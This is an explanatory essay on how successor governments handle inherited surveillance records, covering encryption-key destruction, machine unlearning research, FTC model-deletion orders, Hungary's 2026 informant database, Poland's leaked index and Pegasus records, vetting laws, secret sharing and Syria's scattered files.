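Destroying the encryption key leaves the scrambled data in place, but nobody can turn them back into records. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a computer that tried a billion billion a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. This assumes that the software chose the key at random and that nobody finds a much better attack than guessing.

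The method takes seconds and also covers backups the administrator has forgotten, provided the software encrypted them with the same key. A system could also use a separate key for each person's records, which would let the police erase one person's records without affecting anyone else's.

Most of the weaknesses come from how people handle the keys and data, not from the encryption itself. Administrators copy master keys so that they won't lose the whole database if a device breaks, and any of those copies can unlock it. In *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the US standards agency NIST advises against relying on key destruction if someone stored sensitive data on a device before turning encryption on. Destroying a key also doesn't erase an unencrypted spreadsheet that an officer exported last year, and most face search systems decrypt the templates to compare them.

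The equipment may be faulty too. In *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel (2019) examined solid-state drives that encrypt their own contents. They could recover the data from several models without the password, because the manufacturers had not properly tied the encryption key to the password. An administrator who trusted such a drive would see no sign of the flaw.

The speed of cryptographic erasure is also dangerous. The NIS needed a furnace and at least six months to destroy 44 tons of records, so journalists and a lawyer had time to find out and object. As early as 1991, its guidelines favoured microfilm and electronic storage partly because staff could erase them quickly. A modern service could destroy far more within minutes. If the search log were encrypted with the same key as the footage, erasing that key would destroy the evidence against the police along with the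 records of their victims.

An officer might also claim to have destroyed the encryption key but secretly keep a copy. The new government would then hold an archive it could not read, while the officer could read all of it with just a copy of the encrypted data. Splitting the key among several holders makes this harder.

### Removing one person from a model

Trained models need a different approach because they do not store Dorota's data in any single place. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

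Removing her photographs from a face recognition model's training data would hardly affect how well it recognised her, since the model also recognises people whose photographs it wasn't trained on. Deleting her face template and her watchlist entry would help her much more. A language model trained on informants' reports is a greater danger to her, because such models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them word for word.

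Even if engineers removed every trace of one person's data from a model that scores people for disloyalty, the model would still pick out people who behave as that person did. This removal, called unlearning, protects the people whose data developers used to train the model, but a successor regime can use the model against anybody.

Unlearning is most reliable when engineers plan for it before training starts. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) divide the training data into separate portions, train one model on each, and combine the models' answers, for example by a vote. If there are twenty portions and all of Dorota's data are in the seventh, engineers delete her data and retrain only the seventh model. They can save more time by restarting from a version of that model saved before it was trained on her data. This is exact unlearning, because no model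 still in use has learned from her data.

The savings vary. Bourtoule and colleagues removed data 4.6 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records, but only 1.4 times as fast on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also shrink as more people ask for deletion. If k people have their data in random portions out of S, the expected number of portions to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ)

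With twenty portions, one request means retraining one model, ten mean retraining about eight, and fifty mean retraining about eighteen. A government that wanted to remove thousands of former dissidents might as well retrain all twenty. It would also have to keep everyone else's data for the retraining, which it can't do if it wants to empty the archive.

Few developers divide their data this way, so engineers usually have to work on a finished model. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had never had the data. One common method looks for weights that minimise

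error on the data to keep − λ × error on the data to remove

The minus sign rewards the model for doing badly on the data to be removed. The number λ controls the balance between removing that data and preserving everything else the model can do, which too strong a push for removal would damage.

Hiding information in a language model is much easier than removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. Accuracy on the rest of those facts, which were not in the retraining data, returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning.

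Sometimes the information comes back without anyone attacking the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a language model's general abilities. After unlearning, the models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge meant to be removed. The researchers then rounded the weights to 4 bits each, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, and the figure rose to 83 percent. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that they often rounded to the same values as the original weights.

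An old copy of the model makes deleted data easier to extract, even after exact unlearning. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, compared a language model from before the deletion with the retrained one. The differences gave clues to the deleted text, and in some tests the comparison doubled the researchers' success at extracting it. A vendor that kept last year's version of a police model could try the same comparison.

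*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a more promising method, which trains a fresh model to imitate the answers of one that has been through unlearning. The fresh model learned the behaviour but little of the hidden knowledge. A version of the method that needs less computing power, at its strongest setting, produced a model that resisted recovery of that knowledge as well as one retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent as much computing power as the retraining. The researchers tested that version on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, so it may not work as well on a model trained on a real secret police archive.

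### Orders to delete whole models

A government can avoid most of these difficulties by deleting the entire model. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has ordered several companies to do this after they obtained data improperly.

The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, covered any algorithms or equations derived from that data. But the company had filed for bankruptcy the year before, so little of it was left to punish if it disobeyed.

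In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose photo storage app had used some customers' pictures to develop face recognition without properly telling them. The company had to delete the face templates of people who had not consented, as well as the models it had built with customers' photographs. It also had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. The order did not bind the businesses that bought Everalbum's technology.

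The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches. The FTC banned the company for five years from using the technology for security. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any models developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

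These orders bar a company from keeping a model it built from data it should not have had. A successor government could apply the same rule to a dictator's risk-scoring software, which would be much simpler than removing millions of people from it one at a time. The FTC can take a business to court for disobeying, but it has no power over a police force or a foreign intelligence service. A new government would need its own law, and probably help from other countries if the vendor was abroad.

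Deleting the model also destroys evidence of how it scored people. Dorota's lawyer might want to run it again to find out why it scored her at 71. A court could order that a sealed copy be kept for that purpose, but someone would have to guard it.

### Checking that the data are gone

An auditor with a complete list of the places where the police stored Dorota's records can visit each one and watch engineers wipe the disks. The auditor can then try to read the disks, check that the old key no longer opens the backups, and search other police systems for exact copies of the deleted files.

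Someone checking whether the police deleted their records can't search a place that isn't on her list. Finding one surviving copy would catch the police in a lie, but finding none could mean that there are none or that she looked in the wrong places. Even a small failure rate adds up across many copies. If each of 20 copies independently had a 95 percent chance of complete deletion, the chance that all 20 were gone would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

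The same difficulty applies to models. The unlearning has failed if the auditor can get a language model to reproduce a sentence from Dorota's file, but if she can't, a better test might still succeed, as it did when Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights. Examining the weights may not show whether the model was trained on the file either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with and without a particular record can lead to almost identical weights. The auditor would need the engineers' account of how they trained the model, and would have to trust it.

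Authorities therefore often fall back on sworn statements, as the FTC did with Everalbum. These give an official a reason to be careful, but the official may be mistaken or lying. In South Africa, the former head of the government's Security Secretariat swore that the NIS had kept a full set of the apartheid security council's papers, but there were large gaps when the national archives received them in 1995. Archivists could check his statement against the papers, but nobody can check a claim that records were destroyed that way. Georgians did not learn that copies of their tapes still existed until someone put them online.

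## What happens when the records are opened?

A new government that keeps its predecessor's surveillance records has to decide who may read them. It can open them to the people the old regime watched, to officials who vet candidates for public jobs, to researchers or to everyone. German law gives the first three groups access after archivists redact other victims' private information. On 4 November 2026, Hungary published the names of tens of thousands of alleged informants online. The list wrongly included a man the secret police had been watching, and the archive apologised to him within a day.

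Wider access makes old secrets less useful to blackmailers. It also spreads the mistakes in the records to readers who can't check them.

### Why Hungary waited 36 years

Hungary's communists negotiated their way out of power in 1989 and 1990, and the interior ministry kept most of the surviving state security files. Gergő Bendegúz Cseh, who runs the archive that now holds them, says in Ancsy's *Több tízezer egykori ügynök nevét hozzák nyilvánosságra* (2026) that no outside experts supervised the files until 1997.

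Parliament first tried vetting, through a 1994 law that threatened to name elected officials who had been informants unless they resigned. Nobody found to be an informant resigned, even after being named publicly, according to *The Opening of the State Security Archives of Central and Eastern Europe*, a conference paper comparing several countries (Maddrell, 2013).

In 2002 Hungarians learned that their new prime minister, Péter Medgyessy, had worked as a communist secret agent. The following year parliament gave people who had been under surveillance the right to learn who had reported on them. Apart from them, only researchers with the archive's permission could use the files (Hürriyet Daily News, *Hungary opens communist-era informer files*, 2026).

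The political scientist Monika Nalepa explains such delays in *Skeletons in the Closet* (2010), which compares Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Communist leaders would give up power peacefully only if the opposition promised not to expose them, and the opposition could easily break that promise after winning an election. But the secret police had recruited people inside the opposition, and opposition leaders didn't know how many. Opening the files might ruin their own colleagues, so they had a selfish reason to keep the promise.

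That reason weakens as new parties appear with fewer old members to protect. Former communists who expect to lose power may also pass a mild vetting law to make a harsher one less likely.

Hungary only partly fits this account. Péter Magyar, who beat Viktor Orbán in the April 2026 election and then opened the files, was eight when communist rule ended, and his Tisza party had never held seats in the national parliament before. But Orbán's party, Fidesz, began in 1988 as a movement of young opponents of the regime, so it should also have had relatively little to fear from the files. Orbán's name did not appear in the database, despite rumours that it would.

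According to *Hungary Publishes Communist-Era Informant Files Online* (Gaál, 2026), Magyar says that governments of Fidesz and its Christian Democrat allies rejected 25 proposals between 2010 and 2026 to publish the files. Perhaps some of their colleagues had something to hide, or they liked having files that the public couldn't read. The names released so far don't show why the governments rejected the proposals.

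### What the Hungarian database contains

The Hungarian government first planned to start publishing the agent files on 22 October, according to Népszava's *Döntött a Tisza-kormány, 2026. október 22-én elkezdik nyilvánosságra hozni a magyarországi ügynökaktákat* (2026). Parliament passed the law in September, and the site opened on 4 November. Visitors can search by name, code name, and place and date of birth.

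| Record | Contents | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No. 6 cards | Identity on the front; recruitment and length of service on the back | About 25,000 |
| B logs | Five registers of recruitment files, from 1957 to 1962 | About 25,000 |
| H register | Personal details and code names, on magnetic tape | About 55,000 |
| B files (due by 25 February 2027) | An officer's account of the informant's career, often 20 to 50 pages and sometimes hundreds | More than 9,000 |

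The sources overlap, and the archive expected 50,000 to 60,000 different names in total. If the total is about 60,000 and the tapes supply 55,000 of them, about 5,000 people appear only on paper. At least 10,000 must appear only on tape, because the cards and logs together cover at most 50,000 people. A visitor who looks up someone recorded only on tape finds a few basic details in a table, with no scanned card to check them against.

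The tapes are incomplete. The secret police began using them in the 1970s and recorded only events after 1970, and someone later deleted part of the data. RTL.hu's *1,1 millióan kerestek rá az ügynöklistákra* (2026) reports that the tapes originally covered 150,000 to 160,000 people, and that data on about 55,000 of them was recoverable.

Some records remain closed. Magyar said releasing the files of the communist foreign intelligence branch could cause serious international problems. The archive is removing the personal details of victims and bystanders from the roughly one million pages of B files. Staff have to find sensitive details, such as illnesses and sexual habits, one at a time.

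Magyar's main argument for opening the rest was that secrecy had let people use the files to blackmail others and silence opponents. He also argued that most of the blame belonged to party leaders, the heads of the secret services and the officers who recruited people through threats or money. But the first release mainly exposed the people those officers had recruited. According to Cseh, most were ordinary people such as pub landlords, shopkeepers, bus drivers and farmers. The B files should correct this imbalance a little, since the archive will leave the officers' names in them.

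### Listed, but not necessarily an informant

The secret police registered the people named in the database, but some of them may never have informed on anybody. Before the release, *Hungary prepares to release Communist-era records revealing state security agents and informants* (Spike, 2026) described the people in the records as officers, informants, collaborators "or recruitment targets". In RTL.hu's *Holnaptól kereshetőek az ügynökakták* (2026), the historian Csaba Katona warned that the documents could include people who had refused to be recruited.

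István Papp, a historian at the archive, says in Ancsy's *Történész* (2026) that the secret police worked like an army and registered every stage of a recruitment. An officer might pick someone out, talk to him and even get his signature, but never receive a useful report. Papp says that other people produced volumes of reports but have no surviving registration.

The cards usually give a reason for the recruitment, and in about 90 percent of cases it is "patriotic". Papp wouldn't draw conclusions from that word, because officers wanted to believe that their informants had joined out of conviction, and "patriotic" looked better on the form than blackmail.

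László Eörsi, a historian of the 1956 uprising, knows of people who agreed to inform but reported nothing and took great risks by turning against the authorities. Such a person may look much like a willing informant on a No. 6 card. The B files should help distinguish the two, but they cover fewer than one in five of the people listed.

Not being on the list proves little either. The archive estimates that the secret police had about 150,000 informants over four decades, and it knows the names of only about a third. Suppose an employer thinks there is an even chance that a man was an informant, then searches for him and finds nothing. An informant had about a two-in-three chance of being missing, so the probability that the man was one becomes

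(0.5 × ⅔) ÷ (0.5 × ⅔ + 0.5) = 0.4

The search has lowered it from 50 percent to 40 percent, which is hardly enough to clear anyone.

### How 164 victims became informants

Sándor Lezsák hosted a famous opposition meeting in the village of Lakitelek in 1987 and later sat in parliament for many years. On 4 November the new database listed him as an informant. Gondola's *Bődületes hibát követett el az ÁBTL* (2026) printed an apology in which the archive said Lezsák was on the tapes as someone under surveillance. It also printed his reply that he had again become a victim of "neo-communism".

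The secret police had given each name a code for the person's role. In infoGyőr's *Ügynökakták* (2026), Cseh said that code 05 meant the person was under surveillance, but the archive's system misread it. He gave a slightly different account a few days later, which Haász (2026) reported in *Összesen 164 embert tüntettek fel valótlanul ügynökként*. He said the archive had received the tape data from the domestic security service as one unstructured mass, and a code ended up in the wrong place in 164 cases while staff were separating the data into fields. He also said the tapes were in extremely bad condition.

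The mistake affected only about 0.3 percent of the names from the tapes, but it led to victims being accused of having worked for the people who spied on them.

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 164, archive staff would have needed to pick about 1,000 names from the tapes at random and check each one against the original data. If the system simply misread code 05, checking a few records for every code would have been an easier way to catch the error, but that might not have worked if the codes had moved during processing.

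The archive deleted Lezsák's entry that night and corrected the database by 6 November. Grica's *Péterfalvi Attila* (2026) reported that the data protection authority had opened an investigation. Magyar apologised publicly, and Lezsák announced that he would sue. RTL.hu's *Lezsák Sándor milliókat kaphat a téves ügynökvád miatt* (2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Lezsák could receive millions of forints (at least several thousand euros). The same report says that Cseh had not offered to resign, despite an earlier promise. Three days later, RTL.hu's *Pontosan kellene lezárni a múltat* (2026) reported that he had offered to resign but had not left his post.

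Fidesz demanded that three ministers resign and that the government take the site down until it could guarantee the data. János Bóka, who leads the party in parliament, said the archivists had worked under enormous political pressure and with little time, according to Vajdaság MA's *Ügynökakták* (2026). He had objected to the release on its first day because it came without context or analysis.

Fidesz had kept the files shut for 16 years, so its sudden interest in doing the job properly is hard to trust. Bóka's complaint about haste still seems right, because publishing the tapes together with the B files in February would have meant a delay of less than four months, after a wait of 36 years. But demanding a guarantee that every entry is true would keep the site closed for good, since no archive of secret police files could give one.

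By 9 November, 1.1 million people had searched the database, in a country of fewer than ten million. Katona worried that the mistake would make them doubt the correct entries too.

Some disputes are about whether a person in the records was an informer or a target, and have nothing to do with software. László Nógrádi, a former Christian Democrat minister who appears in the database, says he was under surveillance himself and that officials made out a card on him without his knowledge during his military service. In a letter quoted in Bábel's *A volt KDNP-s miniszter, Nógrádi László szerint megfigyelt volt, nem pedig megfigyelő* (2026), he denies ever having reported on anyone. His account is consistent with Papp's description of the registers, but a card alone cannot confirm or refute it.

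Hungary's National Remembrance Committee, a state body of historians, warned on 13 November against letting suspicion fall on innocent people (interview by Nótin, 2026, *Történészek figyelmeztetnek*). Most people who were going to look up a neighbour had probably done so by then.

### Poland's leaked index

Something similar happened in Poland in 2005, but without a government decision. Bronisław Wildstein, a journalist at the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, copied an index from the reading room of the Institute of National Remembrance, which holds Poland's communist secret police files. He passed it to other journalists and it soon appeared on the internet. His newspaper dismissed him.

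The "Wildstein list" was an index of about 240,000 entries. It mixed secret police officers and informants with people the police had only thought of recruiting, and it did not mark which was which. An archivist could find out by using an entry's file number to look up the file, but people who read the list on the internet did not have the files.

The list also gave no dates of birth, so anyone with a common name could appear to be on it. Many worried people turned to the institute, and parliament changed the law to let them ask whether the entry under their name was about them. The change helped people who only shared a name with someone on the list, but it did much less for a man whom the police had considered recruiting in 1974 and then forgotten, because the entry was about him.

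Hungary avoided the problem of shared names by publishing birth details. It had no equally simple way to separate informants from people who had refused to inform, because the officers who filled in the registers hadn't always distinguished between them.

### Can secret police files be trusted?

Secret police officers wrote for their superiors, who wanted accurate information and sometimes checked it. They had little reason to invent an entire network of informants for readers forty years later. But they had reason to exaggerate, because a successful recruitment looked good on their record. Cseh thinks that the contents are not always true and that the files are certainly very incomplete.

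Several kinds of evidence together are much stronger than an index card alone. A signed agreement shows that someone consented, though perhaps under threat. Handwritten reports show what the person passed on, and a receipt shows a payment. If a report is also in the file of the person it describes, a forger would have had to alter both files.

Files can change after a regime falls, too. Maddrell describes how Romania's new intelligence service held back or removed records of the Securitate, the communist secret police, and kept the card index that matched code names to real names. Some Romanians suspect that officials altered files to make innocent people look like informants. Leaks to the press damaged politicians who had risen since 1989, while nobody found the files of the leading communists.

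Courts can test an entry if both sides can see the evidence. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Slovakia in the case of Ivan Turek. He had been refused a security clearance because the Czechoslovak secret police had registered him as a collaborator. To clear his name, he had to show the Slovak courts that the police had broken their own rules when they registered him, but those rules were secret. In 2007 the European Court ruled against Poland because Tadeusz Matyjek, a member of parliament accused of lying about his past, could read the classified evidence only in a secure office and could not take his notes away.

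Even a fair trial can use only the records available to it. In 2000 a Polish court accepted a statement by Lech Wałęsa, the former president and Solidarity leader, that he had not been an informant. In 2016 the Institute of National Remembrance took a file from the house of a dead communist interior minister. It contained an agreement to inform and receipts signed with the code name "Bolek". Handwriting experts concluded in 2017 that Wałęsa had written them, which he denies. The minister had kept the file at home for more than 25 years, so he had information about a Polish president that the court lacked.

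### Opening the files to vetting bodies

Vetting bodies see more of a file than someone searching a public list does, and they can ask the person named in it for an explanation. The countries in Maddrell's comparison attached very different consequences to what these bodies found.

| Country | Year of law | What happened to a former informant |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1991 | The employer decided |
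| Czechoslovakia | 1991 | A five-year ban from public office and prominent private jobs |
| Hungary | 1994 | Publication of the name, unless the official resigned |
| Poland | 1997 | A ban, but only for lying about the past |
| Romania | 1999 | Publication of the finding |

German employers appear to have used their freedom to decide, since many former informants kept their jobs. Nobody knows how many lost them. One estimate is between 60,000 and 100,000 by 1996, and another is just over 10,000.

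Unlike the others, Poland's rule left blackmailers little to use against an official who admitted having been an informant, because that official kept the job. The drawback is that voters and colleagues had to accept a known former informant in office.

Romania's vetting council did not win the public's trust. Political parties nominated its governing members, and in 2000 it had time to check only about 4,500 election candidates. About 450 of them had informant files, but the council ruled that only 38 had worked for the Securitate. Two-thirds of the 38 belonged to the pro-democracy coalition then in power, and some were former political prisoners. The council may have had good grounds for clearing the rest, since having a file doesn't make someone an informant. But it did not have the whole archive, so it could not show that it had treated the parties equally. In 2008 the Constitutional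 Court annulled all its findings.

In her second book on the subject, *After Authoritarianism* (2022), Nalepa uses data from countries around the world to examine whether transitional justice helps democracy. She separates measures that expose secret collaborators from purges that dismiss people who openly worked for the old regime. Exposure tends to be followed by better democracy, while purges have a more mixed record.

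She explains the difference by whether each measure reveals new information. A politician with a secret past may give in to a blackmailer and vote against the voters' wishes, and exposing the secret removes the blackmailer's leverage. Everyone already knows who ran the old ministries, so dismissing those people reveals nothing new, and the state loses their experience.

The explanation is convincing, but causation is harder to establish. Maddrell argues that Germany opened its files so fully because its courts were strong and its communists weak, and that Romania did not because its courts were weak and its communists strong. Strong courts would also improve a democracy directly, so some of the apparent benefit of opening files may come from the conditions that made opening them possible.

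### People who would rather not know

Some people who have the right to read their own file don't want to. In *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (2022), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the historian Dagmar Ellerbrock studied Germans who had decided not to read the files they believed the Stasi had kept on them. They surveyed well over a hundred people and interviewed some of them at length.

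Many said the information no longer mattered to their lives. Others feared finding out that a relative, friend or colleague had informed on them, and being unable to trust anybody afterwards. Some doubted that the Stasi's account would be true.

People gave these reasons decades later, and their reasons at the time may have been different. The study also can't show whether reading the file would have hurt them as much as they feared. Still, the reasons are sensible, since a woman happily married for forty years may gain very little from learning what her husband signed in 1983.

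German law lets a woman choose whether to find out if her husband is named in the records, because the archive sends her nothing unless she applies. A public database makes it much harder to avoid knowing, since her sister or employer can quickly find his name and tell her. Hungary's 2003 law gave people the same choice, but the 2026 release partly took it away from those whose relatives are listed.

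### Poland's Pegasus records

Hungary's new database stops at 1990, so it excludes any records from Pegasus, a program that Orbán's government bought from the Israeli company NSO Group and that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Poland is a better example of how a new government handles digital surveillance records. The Law and Justice party lost its majority in an ordinary election in October 2023, and Donald Tusk's coalition took over that December.

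In April 2024 the justice minister, Adam Bodnar, told parliament that three Polish agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people.

| Year | People targeted |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 |
| 2018 | 100 |
| 2019 | 140 |
| 2020 | 161 |
| 2021 | 162 |
| 2022 | 9 |

Prosecutors first notified 31 of them, about 5 percent, and asked them to come in as witnesses. Some of the others may have been genuine suspects in terrorism or spying cases, whom an agency would have good reason not to alert. But people who hear nothing cannot tell whether they were under surveillance. A month later, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland's surveillance laws violated the right to privacy, partly because people had no adequate way to find out about surveillance and challenge it.

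The best-documented target is Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the opposition's election campaign in 2019. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had hacked his phone with Pegasus 33 times that year. State television had broadcast doctored versions of messages taken from the phone. The forensic evidence came from the phone itself, so it would have survived even if the agencies had wiped all their records.

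Invoices showed that Poland's anti-corruption agency had paid for Pegasus with 25 million zlotys from a justice ministry fund meant largely for victims of crime. Court files showed that judges had approved most of the surveillance, generally without knowing that the agencies would use a program that could copy years of old messages as well as intercept new ones.

These approvals make the surveillance itself hard to prosecute, because an officer can point to a judge's signature. Prosecutors have made more progress on the payment for Pegasus. In 2024 they charged Michał Woś, a former deputy justice minister, over the transfer. In November 2025 parliament lifted the immunity of his former superior, Zbigniew Ziobro, so that prosecutors could pursue many charges against him, including over the Pegasus payment. Ziobro was already in Budapest, and Orbán's government gave him asylum in January 2026.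 Both men deny wrongdoing.

A parliamentary committee has questioned officials in public since early 2024. Several refused to appear after the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges the previous parliament had chosen, declared the committee unlawful. The police had to bring in a former head of the internal security agency, and later Ziobro. In the new government's first two years, no court convicted anyone for buying or using Pegasus.

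## Which safeguards still work after a hostile change of government?

The rules that protect people in the Stasi's files work because German officials and courts obey them. A hostile successor, one that wants to use the records against the people in them, could dismiss the officials and rewrite the rules. For any safeguard, it helps to ask whether it holds under a hostile successor, whether it keeps the evidence of what the old regime did, and whose cooperation it needs.

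Few safeguards meet all three criteria. Destroying an archive prevents every later government from using it, but also destroys the evidence it holds. An independent archive preserves that evidence only as long as the government doesn't interfere. The safeguards that work best against a hostile government also have to be in place before it takes power, when ministers have little reason to expect such a successor.

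### Before the handover

Officials can leave religion and ethnicity off a form so that a later government can't sort people by them. The Germans got around this in the Netherlands by asking people about their grandparents, and software has since made such workarounds easier. Sania and colleagues describe several "Uyghur detection" algorithms connected to cameras in Xinjiang, which let the police classify people by their faces.

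Leaving out group markers also makes discrimination harder to prove. Amsterdam's developers needed citizenship data to discover that SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged more people without Dutch citizenship. A reasonable compromise is to collect such data only for a small test sample.

Automatic deletion works better, because most of the records are already gone when the new government arrives. A police force that keeps footage for 31 days leaves behind about a month of it, while one that keeps it for five years leaves almost sixty times as much. The new government can switch off deletion on its first day, but that won't restore what has already been deleted. Deletion does depend on honest engineers, and Woodruff and colleagues, who recommend deleting biometric data almost at once, warn that it is hard to guarantee. A 31-day limit also erases evidence of abuse, such as footage of police beating someone,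 so search logs, at least, need to be kept much longer than video.

Keeping databases apart helps only if they don't share an identity number. Austria gives each person a different number in each area of government, such as tax or health, and computes the numbers so that an official can't work out one from another. But a hostile government can still match most records by name and date of birth, or by photograph.

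A bigger change is to keep people's biometric data on their own devices. When Dorota unlocks her phone with her face, the phone compares the picture with a template that never leaves the device. An identity system can work the same way. Her phone checks her face, then sends the office a signed message that the right person is there. Woodruff and colleagues recommend using the device as an intermediary wherever feasible. They also favour one-time credentials, which would let a tram company check that Dorota had a valid pass without linking her Tuesday and Wednesday trips.

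If face data is stored only on each person's own phone, a new government inherits no central store of faces, and little evidence is lost. The scanners the Taliban captured also stored profiles on the device, but those devices belonged to soldiers, not to the people profiled. Storing the data on personal phones suits identity cards, welfare and transport, which new rulers have often used to find people. It doesn't work for street cameras that look for strangers, because they have to compare faces with a list that the police hold. The police can also still seize someone's phone and hold it up to the owner's face.

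### Splitting a key among five holders

When records are too dangerous to leave readable but too valuable to destroy, the old government can encrypt them and divide the key among several people so that nobody can open the archive alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the key is 42. (A real one can have 78 digits.) The software picks two random numbers, here 17 and 5, and uses them in a formula:

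f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x²

It works out the formula for each of five holders, divides the result by 101 and keeps the remainder as that holder's share.

| Holder | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the national archivist | 42 + 17 + 5 = 64 | 64 |
| 2, a court | 42 + 34 + 20 = 96 | 96 |
| 3, a university abroad | 42 + 51 + 45 = 138 | 37 |
| 4, an international organisation | 42 + 68 + 80 = 190 | 89 |
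| 5, an archive in another country | 42 + 85 + 125 = 252 | 50 |

The software then deletes the key and the two random numbers. Any three holders can recover the key, because three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would calculate

3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59

and add 101 to get 42. Holders 2, 3 and 4 would calculate

6 × 96 − 8 × 37 + 3 × 89 = 547

and divide by 101, which also leaves 42. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public.

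Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the key. For every possible key from 0 to 100, exactly one pair of random numbers fits both shares, so all 101 keys remain equally likely. A faster computer or a more capable AI could not narrow them down.

A hostile government would therefore pressure the holders themselves. If each holder independently has the same chance of giving in, the chance that at least three do is as follows.

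| Chance that each holder gives in | One person holds the key | Three of five needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% |

Splitting the key helps only if the holders are hard to coerce. If they are easy to coerce, it does harm, because the government can pressure all five and needs only three to give in. Five officials in the same capital would also not be independent, since the police could arrest them all in one night, so three of the holders in the table of shares are abroad. If both holders at home give in, the government has only two shares, which are not enough to open the archive. But the three foreign holders could open it without the agreement of anyone in the country, so they shouldn't all answer to the same government.

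A holder could also lie. If the university gave 38 instead of 37, the first calculation would produce 43 and the archive would stay shut. The interrogators would soon know that somebody had lied but not who, which might put every holder in more danger. And if three holders lose or destroy their shares, nobody can ever recover the evidence.

Splitting a decryption key among several holders protects an archive only while nobody is using it. A working camera network needs its key in the computer's memory all the time, so whoever captures the network while it is running doesn't need the holders' shares.

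### A plan for the last week

Governments that fall to an enemy often fall quickly, as Afghanistan's did, and a frightened official with an hour to act will probably delete either nothing or the wrong things. A deletion plan, written in advance, lists the records that the likely successor could use to find people it wants to hurt, such as judges' home addresses. It also specifies which event triggers deletion, who gives the order, and who gives it if that person has fled.

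Before wiping the local records, staff should send an encrypted copy abroad with a split key and check that it arrived intact. If the government survives, it can then get the data back. Without that copy, a false alarm could be disastrous, since a government that deletes its army payroll during a war may not be able to pay its soldiers.

Officials who want to destroy evidence, as South Africa's security services did, can also use a deletion plan as cover. A plan should therefore never allow the deletion of search logs or written orders, and someone outside the agency should confirm that the sealed copy exists before anyone deletes the original. Both rules work only if officials are willing to follow them while the state is collapsing, which is hard to count on.

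Freezing is better for systems that put nobody in immediate danger. Technicians cancel every password, disconnect the network, shut down the servers and seal the room. Shutting down the servers clears the encryption keys from memory. Freezing keeps the evidence in place, but it keeps a hostile successor out only if the keys are stored somewhere else.

Search logs need protection from police who served the old government as well as those who serve the new one. One method uses a hash, which is a short string of digits computed from a record. Changing even one letter of the record produces a different string. Each new log entry includes the hash of the one before it, and the system sends the latest hash to an outside body every night. If an officer later removes one of his searches, the hashes no longer match, and the outside body can show that somebody tampered with the log. It can't show what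 the missing entry contained unless it also keeps a copy of the log. The method also doesn't help if officers give vague reasons for their searches, as they did with Flock Safety's cameras, so the system should require a case number for every search.

### Syria's scattered files

Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, less than two weeks after rebels began their offensive. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2025) describes signs in mid-December that people had deliberately removed or burned evidence at some sites. By early January the new authorities had taken steps to secure many of the sites. According to NoonPost, an association of former detainees said thieves had taken computers from the control room of Sednaya prison.

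Bassam al-Ahmad, who runs the group Syrians for Truth and Justice, told al-Adawi, Kur and Bazat (*Evidence War, An Open Battle in Syria*, 2026) that the rebels could have prevented or limited some of these losses with better organisation. The losses matter because the fate of some 250,000 people remains unknown, according to AFP's *In new Syria, daughter seeks truth on missing Assad-era detainees* (2026).

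Private groups rescued many records. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *An Archive of Assad Government Documents* describes how the centre's staff collected and digitised more than a million documents from prisons and from military and intelligence buildings. The centre gave the originals to the new government. It publishes redacted copies and searches the full versions for families who ask about a missing relative. Lawyers have used the documents in criminal trials in Europe and North America.

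Other records left the country without permission. The German broadcaster NDR obtained more than 134,000 intelligence files and shared them with ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists. NDR also obtained more than 33,000 photographs documenting the deaths of over 10,200 prisoners. According to ICIJ's *Frequently asked questions about the Damascus Dossier investigation*, a military police officer in charge of evidence had secured the hard drive containing the photographs. German authorities and a Syrian legal organisation in Germany received the photographs separately. The Irish Times' *Inside Assad's surveillance state* (2025) reports that journalists believe the Syrian authorities also have the leaked files.

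Early copying, much of which happened by luck, has put this evidence in so many places that no government in Damascus could now destroy all of it. But nobody controls who reads the files, which include the names of former intelligence staff. The confusion also helps forgers. Al-Ahmad told al-Adawi and colleagues that some pictures people had linked to the disappearance of one family's children turned out to be AI-generated. If rescuers had published a hash of each file on the day they found it, anyone could check whether a picture that surfaced later was among the files. The hashes would not reveal the files' contents or prove that what the secret police wrote was true.

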